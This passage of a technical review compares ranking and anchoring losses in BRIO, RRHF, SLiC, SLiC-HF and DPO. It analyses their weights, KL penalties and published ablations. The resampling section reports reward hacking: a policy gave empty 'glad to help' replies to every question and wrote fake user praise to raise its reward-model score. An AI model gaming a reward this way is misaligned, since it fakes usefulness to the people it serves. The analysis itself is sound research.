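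ROUGE is a limited guide to the best value of $\gamma$, since the same metric ranked the training candidates. Training on an order given by BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, also raised ROUGE-1, to 47.53, so the gain is unlikely to come purely from exploiting one metric. *BRIDO* (2025) measured factual accuracy with QAFactEval, which checks a summary's claims using questions and answers. BRIO scored 4.07 on CNN/DailyMail, against 4.55 for BART. However, BRIO was slightly ahead of BART on another measure of consistency, and the human-written summaries scored only 3.46 on QAFactEval, so some of BRIO's lower score may come from writing more like the reference texts.

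### RRHF's loss

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, applied the same approach to chat assistants. They wanted a simpler alternative to proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm then standard in RLHF, which keeps four models in memory during training. In a typical run on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, each prompt has six responses. The starting model writes four, and the other two are the dataset's preferred and dispreferred responses. A reward model, trained to predict human preferences, gives each response $y_i$ a score $r_i$. With $p_i$ as the policy's average token log-probability for $y_i$, the loss is

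$$L = \underbrace{\sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\ p_i - p_j)}_{\text{ranking loss}} \; \underbrace{-\ \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}} \mid x)}_{\text{cross-entropy}}$$

where $y_{\text{best}}$ is the response with the highest reward. With only two responses it would be the preferred one, the target that CPO later used.

Yuan and colleagues dropped BRIO's margins because training worked well without them and tuning $\lambda$ took time. Without margins, a pair adds nothing to the ranking loss once its order is correct. The ranking loss is therefore also at its minimum for a policy that picks every token uniformly at random. With a vocabulary of 32,000, this policy assigns every response an average log-probability of −10.4, so every difference $p_i - p_j$ is zero. BRIO's margins would penalize this policy when the candidates have equal lengths, but in RRHF only the cross-entropy term does.

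RRHF's other important change is to the cross-entropy target. BRIO's target is always a human-written text, while RRHF's can be one of the policy's own outputs. If all responses are collected before training, that target at least stays fixed.

### What a weight of 100 means

Yuan and colleagues gave the two terms equal weight. Following BRIO, they also tried weights of 10 and 100 on the ranking loss in preliminary runs and got worse results, but they report no numbers. Length normalization explains most of the apparent conflict with BRIO, where a weight of 100 was best.

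Cross-entropy, summed over tokens as both papers write it, has a gradient of magnitude 1 with respect to the log-probability of each target token, whatever the target's length. For a ranked pair that has not reached its margin, the gradient with respect to the log-probability of each token in a candidate $y$ has magnitude $\gamma / |y|^{\alpha}$. The relative strength of the two terms therefore depends heavily on $\alpha$. Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to the value that each base model used in beam search, so it varied, and they tuned $\lambda$ and $\gamma$. The table shows the result for their three datasets, all with $\gamma = 100$. The last two columns count each word as one token and assume that every candidate has the average length.

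| Dataset | Average summary length (words) | α | λ | Push per token from one pair | Margin between adjacent ranks (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 55.6 | 2.0 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 3.1 |
| XSum | 23.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 15 | 0.66 |
| New York Times | 123.4 | 2.0 | 0.001 | 0.0066 | 15 |

The same nominal weight is effectively more than 400 times larger on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail. The margins are also misleading, because XSum's $\lambda$ is 100 times larger but requires a smaller difference in log-probability. An exponent of 2 also divides the average log-probability by the length again, so the longer of two summaries with the same average scores higher.

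RRHF corresponds to $\alpha = 1$ and a weight of 1. On a 56-token response, one pair pushes each token with a strength of 0.018, a little over half of BRIO's 0.032 on CNN/DailyMail, even though the nominal weights differ by a factor of 100. Raising RRHF's weight to 100 would make its push about 55 times as strong as BRIO's on CNN/DailyMail, so the poor result is no evidence against BRIO's setting there. BRIO's best candidate also takes part in 15 pairs, compared with five for RRHF's.

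These figures follow the published equations. Many implementations instead average cross-entropy over the tokens, which divides the anchor by the target's length. On CNN/DailyMail, this would make the ranking loss about 56 times heavier relative to the anchor. Copying a weight from one method to another therefore requires checking both normalizations in the code.

By the same calculation, at $\gamma = 1000$ one pair pushes on a token about a third as strongly as cross-entropy does, and a candidate whose 15 pairs all fall short of their margins gets a push about 5 times as strong as cross-entropy. So even the extreme setting in BRIO's $\gamma$ sweep on CNN/DailyMail was far from removing the anchor. XSum is a better test of a weak anchor because the ranking loss was much heavier there, at least until the pairs reached their margins. BRIO still raised ROUGE-1 on XSum to 49.07, from 47.46 for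 PEGASUS, its base model on that dataset. A fairly small but nonzero amount of likelihood training may be enough.

### The missing ablation

Yuan and colleagues removed the ranking loss from RRHF to test whether the method needs it. They trained Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned to follow instructions. They then measured the average reward of its responses and their perplexity under GPT-2, which is low when GPT-2 assigns a text high probability.

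| Training | Reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, no further training | −1.18 | 14.34 |
| Cross-entropy only | −1.14 | 14.74 |
| Cross-entropy and ranking loss | −1.03 | 14.37 |

Training on the best response alone gained 0.04, and the ranking loss added another 0.11. Three runs of a closely related setting gave −1.01, −1.02 and −1.05, so the gain from the ranking loss is larger than the usual variation between runs.

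RRHF keeps the cross-entropy term in all its experiments, including the appendix on film reviews and the training of Wombat, a chat model trained on responses ranked by ChatGPT. It therefore provides good evidence that ranking improves on imitation, but no evidence of how this ranking loss behaves without the cross-entropy term. Given the random-token optimum, a run without the term would have been worth the few hours it would have taken.

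### Resampling during training

The most informative experiment in *RRHF* went wrong. Yuan and colleagues had the policy generate new responses during training, instead of using responses sampled beforehand, and scored them with the reward model each time. They compared drawing new samples after every three passes through the data with updating the sampling model every 32 training steps. All runs kept the two responses from the dataset.

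| Samples drawn | Reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Once, before training | −1.02 | 14.75 |
| Again before a second round | −0.96 | 14.31 |
| Again before a third round | −0.94 | 14.51 |
| From a model updated every 32 steps | 0.34 | 63.78 |
| From a model updated every 32 steps, with a KL penalty | −0.86 | 19.76 |

The reward of 0.34 is by far the highest in the table, but the responses were useless. The policy thanked the user, said it was glad to help and offered more help, whatever the question was. In the previous section's failures, probability moved to text that nobody had rewarded, whereas here the reward model scored the empty responses highly and training optimized the reward as intended.

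A KL penalty repaired most of the damage. Yuan and colleagues put it into the reward, as PPO does:

$$\tilde r = r - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

where the ratio compares the two models' probabilities for the response, $\beta$ is 0.01, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. In PPO, this reward sets the size of each update. RRHF uses rewards only to order the responses, so the penalty can only change which response beats which, and which one becomes the cross-entropy target. Suppose a stock response of 50 tokens has become $e^2$, or about seven, times as probable at each token since training began. Its log-ratio is 100, and it loses one point of reward. That is most of the 1.2-point gap between the two online runs, and often enough for a normal answer to overtake it.

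A smaller experiment in the appendix shows that this kind of collapse is easy to miss. GPT-2 completed film reviews, and a sentiment classifier rewarded positive ones. Online training without a KL penalty raised the reward to 0.990, compared with 0.861 for offline RRHF, and perplexity was 32.08 for both. But the online model recommended the film in the same stock sentence, often twice, whatever review it was completing. Perplexity didn't reveal this because the sentence was fluent. Adding a KL penalty of 0.1 lowered the online reward to 0.635, well below the offline result, so sampling before training gave the better trade-off on this task.

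### Does offline sampling make the KL penalty unnecessary?

Yuan and colleagues argue that PPO needs the KL penalty because the model that generates its samples keeps changing, whereas RRHF samples only before training, so "the KL term degenerates". This is correct in a narrow sense. If the starting model generates the responses and the reward model scores them before any training, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are identical at that point, so the log-ratio is zero for every response and the penalty cannot change the ranking.

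The policy still diverges increasingly from the starting model as training proceeds, but with offline sampling nothing measures the divergence. Fixed samples prevent exploitation of the reward model through stock responses that the starting model never generated, because those responses can't enter the ranking. Probability can still move to text outside the candidate set.

One of the offline runs seems to have drifted in this way, despite its fixed samples and cross-entropy term. When Yuan and colleagues trained the base model LLaMA on samples from diverse beam search, the perplexity of its output under GPT-2 rose from 20.78 to 67.12, higher than in the online collapse. They suggest that LLaMA's lack of instruction tuning is responsible. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same model ended with a perplexity of 17.03 when trained on samples from ordinary beam search, which had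 similar rewards. Perplexity is a crude measure (the dataset's own dispreferred responses score 121), and without examples of LLaMA's output it is hard to tell how bad the damage was.

### Does cross-entropy fail when the policy writes its own targets?

The online collapse happened with the cross-entropy term in place, which invites the conclusion that such a term can't anchor a policy to its own output. There is a good mathematical argument for this. If the targets are plain samples from the current policy, the average gradient of their log-probability is

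$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0$$

because probabilities always sum to one. On average, a policy trained on its own samples has nothing pulling it back to where it began. RRHF goes a step further and trains on the sample with the highest reward, so the gradient points towards whatever the reward model favours. The anchor is then helping the ranking loss to push. The dataset's responses could still have won and supplied a fixed target, but even the preferred ones have an average reward of only −1.24, so they would rarely beat a policy averaging 0.34.

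The experiments are consistent with this argument but don't prove it. The runs that resampled between rounds also trained on the policy's own best responses, and their perplexity stayed normal for three rounds. In a comparison of 100 pairs, human judges preferred the second-round model in ten and called the other 90 ties. Yuan and colleagues warn, however, that repeated sampling can lead the policy to exploit the reward model, for instance by writing an extra turn in which the user praises it. They cut such turns off before scoring. Self-written targets may be harmful mainly when the policy renews them often and has many chances to exploit the reward.

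The reward also matters. Edunov and colleagues trained their translation models on new candidates at every step, and the models still translated well, even in the risk-only run, which had no anchor. The reward was overlap with a human translation of the same sentence, and no stock phrase scores well on that for every sentence. The human text in the metric therefore provided some of the protection of an anchor, which a learned reward model does not.

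BRIO comes closest to testing a fixed target with new candidates. Liu and colleagues used the trained BRIO model to write a second set of summaries and trained it again, with cross-entropy still on the human-written texts, and ROUGE-1 rose from 47.78 to 48.01. But they resampled only once, and the reward was again based on human text. A proper test would repeat RRHF's run with updates every 32 steps and the same reward model, but always apply cross-entropy to the dataset's preferred response. If the stock responses disappeared, the moving target would be the cause. If they persisted, cross-entropy on a fixed text would also be too weak to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model, and the penalty on drift from the starting model would provide a constraint that likelihood training cannot.

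## SLiC: cross-entropy or KL to the fine-tuned model

Like BRIO, which came out in the same year, SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses a model's own candidate outputs, ordered by closeness to a human-written text. Zhao and colleagues ran a comparison missing from the work on BRIO and RRHF. They trained the same model three ways, with a cross-entropy term, with a KL penalty, and with no anchor, and scored the text each version generated.

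### The calibration stage

SLiC begins with a model fine-tuned on inputs and their reference texts. For every input in that dataset, the model generates a set of candidates by beam search, 15 in most of the experiments. It does this once, before the new training starts.

The next step scores each candidate for similarity to the reference text. Zhao and colleagues take the model's hidden states for both texts and compare spans of 1, 2, 4 and 8 tokens by cosine similarity. Precision is the average similarity between each candidate span and its best match in the reference text, recall is the same measure in the other direction, and the score combines the two. Ranking candidates by ROUGE instead gave almost the same final quality, but the hidden-state score avoids directly optimizing the metric used for testing.

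Training then draws pairs of candidates at random, treats the higher-scoring one as preferred, and minimizes

$$L(\theta) = \max\bigl(0,\ \beta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\bigr) + \lambda L_{\text{reg}}$$

where $L_{\text{reg}}$ is the anchor, which Zhao and colleagues call the regularization loss. The log-probabilities are plain sums, with no length normalization. The fine-tuned model needed normalization at generation time, and lost 5.15% of its average ROUGE score without it. After calibration, switching it off made a difference of only about 0.1 percentage points.

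### Two anchors along one text

Both versions of $L_{\text{reg}}$ follow the reference text token by token. Let $p_t(v)$ be the policy's probability for token $v$ at position $t$, given the input and the reference tokens before that position. Let $q_t(v)$ be the same probability under a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, and $r_t$ the token that the reference text actually has there. Then

$$L_{\text{ce}} = -\sum_t \log p_t(r_t) \qquad\qquad L_{\text{kl}} = \sum_t \sum_v p_t(v) \log \frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

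Cross-entropy is the anchor BRIO uses. The KL version needs the frozen model, and its inner sum runs over the whole vocabulary. (The formula in the SLiC paper lacks this inner sum.)

A position with three possible tokens shows how the two anchors differ. The frozen model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reference text continues with A. The table shows how each anchor pushes the three logits at the starting point and after the ranking loss has moved the policy to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

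| Anchor | Push at the start (A, B, C) | Push after the drift (A, B, C) | Where the push ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on A | +0.50, −0.30, −0.20 | +0.80, −0.30, −0.50 | A at 1 |
| Cross-entropy, averaged over many texts | 0, 0, 0 | +0.30, 0, −0.30 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| KL, summed over the vocabulary | 0, 0, 0 | +0.24, +0.08, −0.32 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| KL, as printed | −0.25, +0.15, +0.10 | −0.013, +0.005, +0.008 | A at 0.18 |

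The full KL penalty has no effect at the start, when the policy and the frozen model are identical. Once the policy has moved, the penalty pulls it back towards the old distribution, including the old probabilities of B and C. Cross-entropy on the single text A raises A's probability from the first step and would continue until A had all the probability.

A dataset contains many texts, though, and this makes the contrast less sharp. Suppose that similar contexts continue with A half the time, with B 30% of the time and with C 20% of the time, as the fine-tuned model predicts. The cross-entropy pushes then cancel at the starting point, and after the drift their average looks much like the KL push. This holds more generally. If the fine-tuned model fits the data, then for a small change $\Delta$ in its weights both anchors are, on average and apart from a constant, approximately

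$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} F \Delta$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the model's predictions change with its weights. The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence matters only at higher order. Similar results from the two anchors are therefore what one should expect while the policy stays close to home.

Cross-entropy and the KL penalty behave differently when the fine-tuned model fits poorly. Calibration reuses the fine-tuning examples, and a large model can nearly always lower its loss on those by memorizing them, so cross-entropy still encourages some memorization, while a KL penalty does not. But if fine-tuning stopped too early, cross-entropy continues useful training, while the KL penalty keeps the policy close to an undertrained model.

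Neither anchor applies to text that the policy generates. RLHF's penalty is the KL divergence between two whole-sequence distributions, which is a sum of next-token divergences averaged over prefixes that the policy generates. SLiC's KL term also uses next-token divergences but takes every prefix from the reference text. A policy could match the frozen model after each of those prefixes and still become repetitive after an opening it generated, and only the sharing of weights between contexts makes this unlikely.

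### The KL formula as printed

The paper's KL loss has only the term for the observed token $r_t$, $p \log (p/q)$, where $p$ is the policy's probability for $r_t$ and $q$ is the fine-tuned model's. This term alone is not a divergence. Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $\log(p/q) + 1$, which is zero at $p = q/e$, so the term is lowest when the policy gives $r_t$ about 37% of its original probability.

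At the starting point, this loss pushes the reference token's probability down, while cross-entropy pushes it up. In the example, the loss still pushes A down very slightly after A has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2. If every token in a 21-token summary were at the loss's minimum, the summary would be $e^{21}$, or more than a billion, times less probable than before. Below the minimum, the loss pushes the token's probability back up, but its gradient with respect to the token's log-probability never exceeds $0.14q$ in magnitude, while that of cross-entropy is always 1.

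The printed formula is most likely shorthand, because Zhao and colleagues describe the loss as a distance between the two models' distributions at each token, which requires the full sum over the vocabulary. Anyone who implements the equation as printed would compute a different loss, and the mistake could go unnoticed for a long time if the term has a small weight.

### The ablation

Zhao and colleagues compared the anchors on four summarization datasets using PEGASUS-Large (about 500 million parameters). Their overall score is the geometric mean of three ROUGE variants, averaged across the datasets. The last column below gives the published gains in that score over the fine-tuned model. The gains for single datasets are calculated from the published ROUGE figures.

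| Anchor | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | RedditTIFU | SAMSum | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 1.3% | 10.2% | 2.3% | 3.48% |
| Cross-entropy | 4.3% | 2.1% | 9.1% | 3.4% | 4.06% |
| KL | 4.7% | 2.2% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 4.09% |

About 85% of the gain remains without an anchor, but Zhao and colleagues recommend the KL penalty and used it for their final 2-billion-parameter models.

On RedditTIFU, the runs with KL and with no anchor have identical scores on all three ROUGE variants, to two decimal places (30.73, 9.68 and 24.05). Two separately trained models would hardly ever agree so exactly. Perhaps the KL weight on that dataset was zero or negligible, or perhaps someone copied a row. The appendix on the ablation states that the learning rate and $\beta$ were fixed but gives no value of $\lambda$. The version published at ICLR defines $\lambda$ but also gives no value for these runs.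 The overall KL figure matches the printed rows to within rounding, so any copying error probably happened before the averaging.

RedditTIFU also has by far the largest gains, and it is the only dataset where cross-entropy did worse than no anchor. On the other three datasets, the overall gains are 2.4% with no anchor, 3.3% with cross-entropy and 3.1% with KL. Cross-entropy is then slightly ahead of KL, and the gain with no anchor is about three quarters of the gain with cross-entropy.

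Another row in the same table further weakens the case for KL. When Zhao and colleagues tuned the learning rate and $\beta$ for the cross-entropy version, its overall gain was 4.27%, compared with 4.09% for the KL version. The whole improvement came from RedditTIFU. The starting checkpoint mattered more than either anchor. In a related set of runs, starting from the fine-tuned model with the best perplexity instead of the best ROUGE raised the gain from 3.96% to 4.93%. On this evidence, the two anchors are tied, and both give a small benefit.

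SLiC's strong performance without an anchor is hard to reconcile with BRIO, which lost its ability to write summaries when trained on its ranking loss alone. Both methods apply a hinge to the model's own candidates, but they differ in length normalization and in how the required margin depends on rank. Neither paper reports how long its unanchored model trained. A policy drifts gradually, so a short enough run would do little damage. If SLiC's run was short, that would explain the difference, but nobody has tested this on these models.

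The ablation is also a poor test for degeneration. ROUGE measures word overlap, and the summaries are short, averaging 21 words on three of the datasets and 50 on CNN/DailyMail, so they have little room to degenerate. Zhao and colleagues also used a more suitable measure, the share of outputs with an immediately repeated word or phrase. On RedditTIFU, calibration lowered this share from 0.90% to 0.12% with length normalization and to 0.03% without it. But they report it only for runs with the cross-entropy term, and it would have been most informative for the unanchored model.

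For the final models, Zhao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 10 and held the product of $\lambda$ and the learning rate at $10^{-5}$, then tuned the learning rate for each of eight tasks. This gives $\lambda = 1$ on five tasks, including CNN/DailyMail and XSum, about 3 on one, and 10 on SAMSum and WebNLG, a task that turns structured data into text. Tuning the learning rate therefore also tuned the balance between the ranking loss and the anchor. All eight tasks improved, but every run had an anchor, so these results don't show how much the anchor contributed.

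### Why SLiC-HF went back to cross-entropy

SLiC-HF replaces similarity to a reference text with human preferences. The policy, T5-Large (770 million parameters), is trained to summarize Reddit posts. In the main variant, the fine-tuned model writes eight summaries of each post, and an 11-billion-parameter ranking model trained on human judgements compares them in a knockout tournament. Each match gives one training pair. The direct variant trains on the human-labelled pairs themselves, which contain summaries that other models wrote.

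Zhao and colleagues chose cross-entropy as the anchor for SLiC-HF, despite the earlier recommendation of KL. They argue that cross-entropy is simpler, performed similarly to KL in the SLiC experiments, and doesn't need a second copy of the weights. SLiC-HF holds one model in memory during training, while PPO holds four. With a KL penalty, SLiC-HF would have needed two. CPO's developers later made a similar argument about memory.

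SLiC's kind of KL penalty does not strictly need the second copy of the model, because the reference texts never change and the frozen model could process them once in advance. But the full penalty would then require storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. For CNN/DailyMail, with about 14 million words of reference text and SLiC's vocabulary of 96,000 tokens, this would take about 2.7 terabytes at two bytes per number (counting each word as one token). Storing only the most probable tokens would take much less space but make the penalty approximate. Cross-entropy needs only the reference texts, so it avoids this storage.

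Zhao and colleagues also write that cross-entropy encourages the policy to stay close to the fine-tuned model, much as RLHF's KL penalty does. This is true when the target texts are ordinary samples from the fine-tuned model, where cross-entropy amounts to a forward KL penalty, as *Preference Goal Tuning* (2024) notes (though it calls this direction "reverse"). SLiC-HF used either the human-written texts from fine-tuning or the tournament winner as targets. A winner out of eight is better than an ordinary sample, so cross-entropy on winners pulls the policy away from the fine-tuned model and, as in RRHF, reinforces the ranking loss.

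### The choice of target text

Zhao and colleagues tested both targets. They ordered the candidates with either the ranking model or a reward model that scores one summary at a time. The win rate is the share of posts for which the ranking model ranked the policy's summary above the human-written one.

| Training | Cross-entropy target | Average words | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | | 23.6 | 44.96% |
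| Further fine-tuning only | tournament winners | 28.3 | 65.43% |
| SLiC-HF, ranking model | human-written texts | 38.0 | 86.21% |
| SLiC-HF, ranking model | tournament winners | 37.5 | 85.51% |
| SLiC-HF, reward model | human-written texts | 38.4 | 82.42% |
| SLiC-HF, reward model | highest-scoring samples | 38.6 | 83.52% |

Human-written targets do 0.7 points better in one comparison and 1.1 points worse in the other. With 6,000 validation posts, the sampling error on each difference is about ±1.3 points, so there is no sign that the choice of target matters. In practice, this means SLiC-HF can work without human-written texts.

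The second row makes this result more surprising. Fine-tuning on the winners alone raises the win rate by 20 points, yet using them as cross-entropy targets alongside the ranking loss works no better than using the human-written texts. Either the policy had already learned from the ranking loss whatever it could learn from the winners, or the cross-entropy term's weight was too small for the choice of target to matter. Zhao and colleagues don't report the value of $\lambda$ and didn't run SLiC-HF without the term, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

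The ranking model that awards the wins is a further weakness, because it also chose the training pairs in half of these runs and agrees with human labels only about 73% of the time. A policy that had learned to exploit its errors would score well. Human ratings are good evidence that the SLiC-HF policy with the winners as its cross-entropy target still wrote well. Raters who were shown four summaries for each of 100 posts chose that policy's summary 73% of the time, against 13% for the human-written one and 5% for the fine-tuned model's. They did not rate a version with a different anchor.

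### Length growth under a cross-entropy term

In the direct variant with cross-entropy on the human-written texts, which average 27 words, the ranking loss fell as it should, but the summaries kept getting longer without leveling off. Zhao and colleagues used the ranking model to pick the best checkpoint, whose summaries averaged 41 words and had a win rate of 82.92%. The win rate alone would not have revealed the problem with length.

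Imitation of longer preferred summaries explains only part of the growth in length. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the preferred summaries alone, its outputs averaged 31 words. The ranking loss made the policy's summaries much longer than the preferred ones. Zhao and colleagues suspect this happened because other models wrote the pairs, so the policy may assign them low probability. This fits the squeezing account, in which penalties on improbable text have the worst side effects. The main variant, trained on the policy's own samples, produced summaries of about 38 words.

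Even 38 words is 60% longer than the fine-tuned model's summaries, although the ranking loss had a margin of only 1 nat. In a tournament of eight, the longest chain of defeats starting from the winner has three links, so the loss can be zero when the winner is only 3 nats above the lowest candidates. Small changes in the relative probability of the training candidates coincided with a large change in what the policy wrote.

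Cross-entropy is poorly suited to stopping the policy from writing longer summaries. To write them, the policy has to become less likely to end the text where it used to. In ordinary training, each reference text contains one end-of-text token, and halving its probability adds only 0.69 to a loss summed over about 27 words. The anchor doesn't cover anything the policy writes after that point. The KL version of SLiC's anchor would have the same gap, because it is computed on the same short texts. A penalty averaged over the policy's own outputs would at least include the extra words. However, the PPO-trained model that Zhao and colleagues used for comparison had such a penalty and still wrote fairly long summaries, at 33 words. Raters preferred SLiC-HF's summaries to that model's 66% of the time, but the advantage largely disappeared when summaries of similar length were compared.

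### SLiC without its anchor

Later in 2023, an overlapping group of researchers dropped the cross-entropy term because it brought no significant improvement. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, trained T5-Large on the same Reddit task and on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. Their finding extends the SLiC ablation to human preferences and to conversation, but it has similar limits. The policy was the same size as in SLiC-HF, and for each run they kept the checkpoint that a reward model scored highest, which can hide damage later in training.

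They also tried a new loss that brings the frozen model back in a different place:

$$\max\bigl(0,\ 1 - \gamma\,(m - m_{\text{ref}})\bigr)$$

Here $m$ is the policy's log-probability margin on the pair, and $m_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen model's. The formula is DPO's loss with a hinge in place of the logistic function. As in DPO, a pair's loss is no lower just because the fine-tuned model already ranked the pair correctly.

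Much of the later literature calls this loss SLiC or something similar. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as the SLiC-HF loss, without a cross-entropy term, and directs readers to the hinge option in the DPO trainer of TRL, a software library for preference training. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) likewise defines SLiC as a hinge loss on normalized log-likelihood. A recent benchmark result for "SLiC" may therefore come from a method that adds a frozen model to the original SLiC-HF and drops its likelihood term.

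## DPO: what the frozen reference model holds in place

SLiC's KL penalty compares the policy with a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model at every position of a text. DPO also keeps a frozen copy, but training doesn't enforce the KL constraint that this copy is usually said to supply. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the constraint as "implicitly integrated" through the reference model. The derivation of DPO shows where the constraint comes from and why training doesn't enforce it.

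### From a KL penalty to a logistic loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the RLHF objective, in which the policy $\pi$ maximizes expected reward minus a KL penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

RLHF approaches this maximum by generating responses and updating the policy. On paper, the solution is exact. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{r(x, y')/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)$$

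Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Substituting this for $r$ turns the objective into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is at most zero and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. It is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. The normalizer $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one, but computing it for a language model is infeasible because it is a sum over every possible response.

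DPO avoids the problem by using the last equation in reverse. Instead of starting from a reward and looking for its optimal policy, it starts from a policy $\pi_\theta$ and asks which reward that policy would be optimal for. The answer, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, is the implicit reward $\hat r = \beta \log (\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that labellers prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma$ of the difference in rewards. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, which cancels, and maximizing the likelihood of the labels gives the DPO loss:

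$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\hat r(x, y_w) - \hat r(x, y_l)\bigr)$$

Dropping the normalizer loses no generality, because two rewards that differ only by a term that depends only on the prompt predict the same labels and have the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that each family of such rewards contains exactly one member of DPO's form, as long as the reference model gives every response nonzero probability, which a softmax always does.

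### One number per pair

Let $m_\theta$ be the policy's log-probability margin on a pair and $m_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model's. Writing out the two implicit rewards and regrouping their terms gives

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta(m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}})\bigr), \qquad \nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma\bigl(\beta(m_{\text{ref}} - m_\theta)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta m_\theta$$

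Rafailov and colleagues' published code computes the loss in this form. For a single pair, the gradient points in the direction $\nabla_\theta m_\theta$, as it would without a reference model. The frozen reference model changes only the weight multiplying this direction, $\sigma(\beta(m_{\text{ref}} - m_\theta))$. The table gives this weight for $\beta = 0.1$.

| | $m_\theta = -5$ | $m_\theta = 0$ | $m_\theta = 5$ |
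|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, $m_{\text{ref}} = -5$ | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| No reference model | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| DPO, $m_{\text{ref}} = 5$ | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

If the reference model favors the rejected response in a pair by 5 nats, and training has brought the policy's margin up to zero, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.38, compared with 0.50 without a reference model. The weights determine how much each pair counts, so these differences can change the overall direction of the step across a batch.

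Since $m_{\text{ref}}$ never changes, developers could compute it once for each pair and then delete the frozen model. For a dataset of 64,000 pairs, the stored values would take up about a quarter of a megabyte, compared with terabytes for SLiC's full KL penalty. These values contain no information about what the reference model would write for a given prompt, so they provide no signal when the policy's own writing drifts.

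DPO's loss on a labelled pair always pushes that pair's margin up, because the gradient weight is positive for every value of $m_\theta$. Unlike SLiC's KL penalty, it never pushes the policy back toward the reference model once the policy has moved. DPO training never computes the KL divergence from the reference model. The KL constraint is a property of $\pi^*$, the policy that DPO would reach under ideal conditions.

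### When training would reach the ideal optimum

Suppose many people label the same pair, and a fraction $p$ of them prefer $y_w$. The remaining labels push the margin the other way, and the pushes balance when

$$m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1 - p}$$

If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the right-hand side is the difference in rewards divided by $\beta$, which equals the margin of $\pi^*$ minus the reference model's margin. So DPO can reproduce the KL-constrained optimum on a pair, but the margin stops growing only because labellers disagree.

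Correct margins determine a whole policy only if a chain of comparisons connects every response to every other. In the earlier example, the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, and the labels cover only A and B. Suppose the labels establish that A's reward is 1 higher than B's. The table shows the exact optimum for three possible rewards for C, with $\beta = 1$ and a reward of 0 for B.

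| Reward for C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.73 |

All three policies fit the labels perfectly, and DPO gives them the same loss. Every policy is the KL-constrained optimum for its own implicit reward, including the last one, whose implicit reward rates C highly. The constraint therefore excludes no policy unless there are comparisons that determine the reward. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the same criticism, that DPO controls the ratio between two responses' probabilities but does not keep either probability close to its value under the reference model.

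The Bradley–Terry model can also be wrong. If two thirds of labellers prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A, no set of rewards can reproduce their choices. The best fit gives all three the same reward, so DPO would leave the policy the same as the reference model.

A typical preference dataset has one or a few pairs of responses per prompt, out of a practically unlimited number of possible ones. Whatever these pairs don't determine, including the likelihood displacement that DPO often causes, depends on how the network generalizes.

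In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues used preference pairs that covered the reference model's outputs much better than usual. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews and had it write four continuations for each of 25,000 short openings. A sentiment classifier ranked the continuations, giving all six possible pairs per opening. They then measured KL divergence from the reference model, which DPO does not compute during training. Across 22 runs of several methods, DPO obtained the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, beating even a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's true scores. This is good evidence that DPO can stay close to its starting model when that model wrote the pairs and the comparisons cover its outputs well. In their summarization and dialogue experiments, other models had written the pairs. For dialogue they also lacked a suitable fine-tuned model,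 so they made a reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred responses, to reduce its mismatch with the data.

### Near-deterministic preferences

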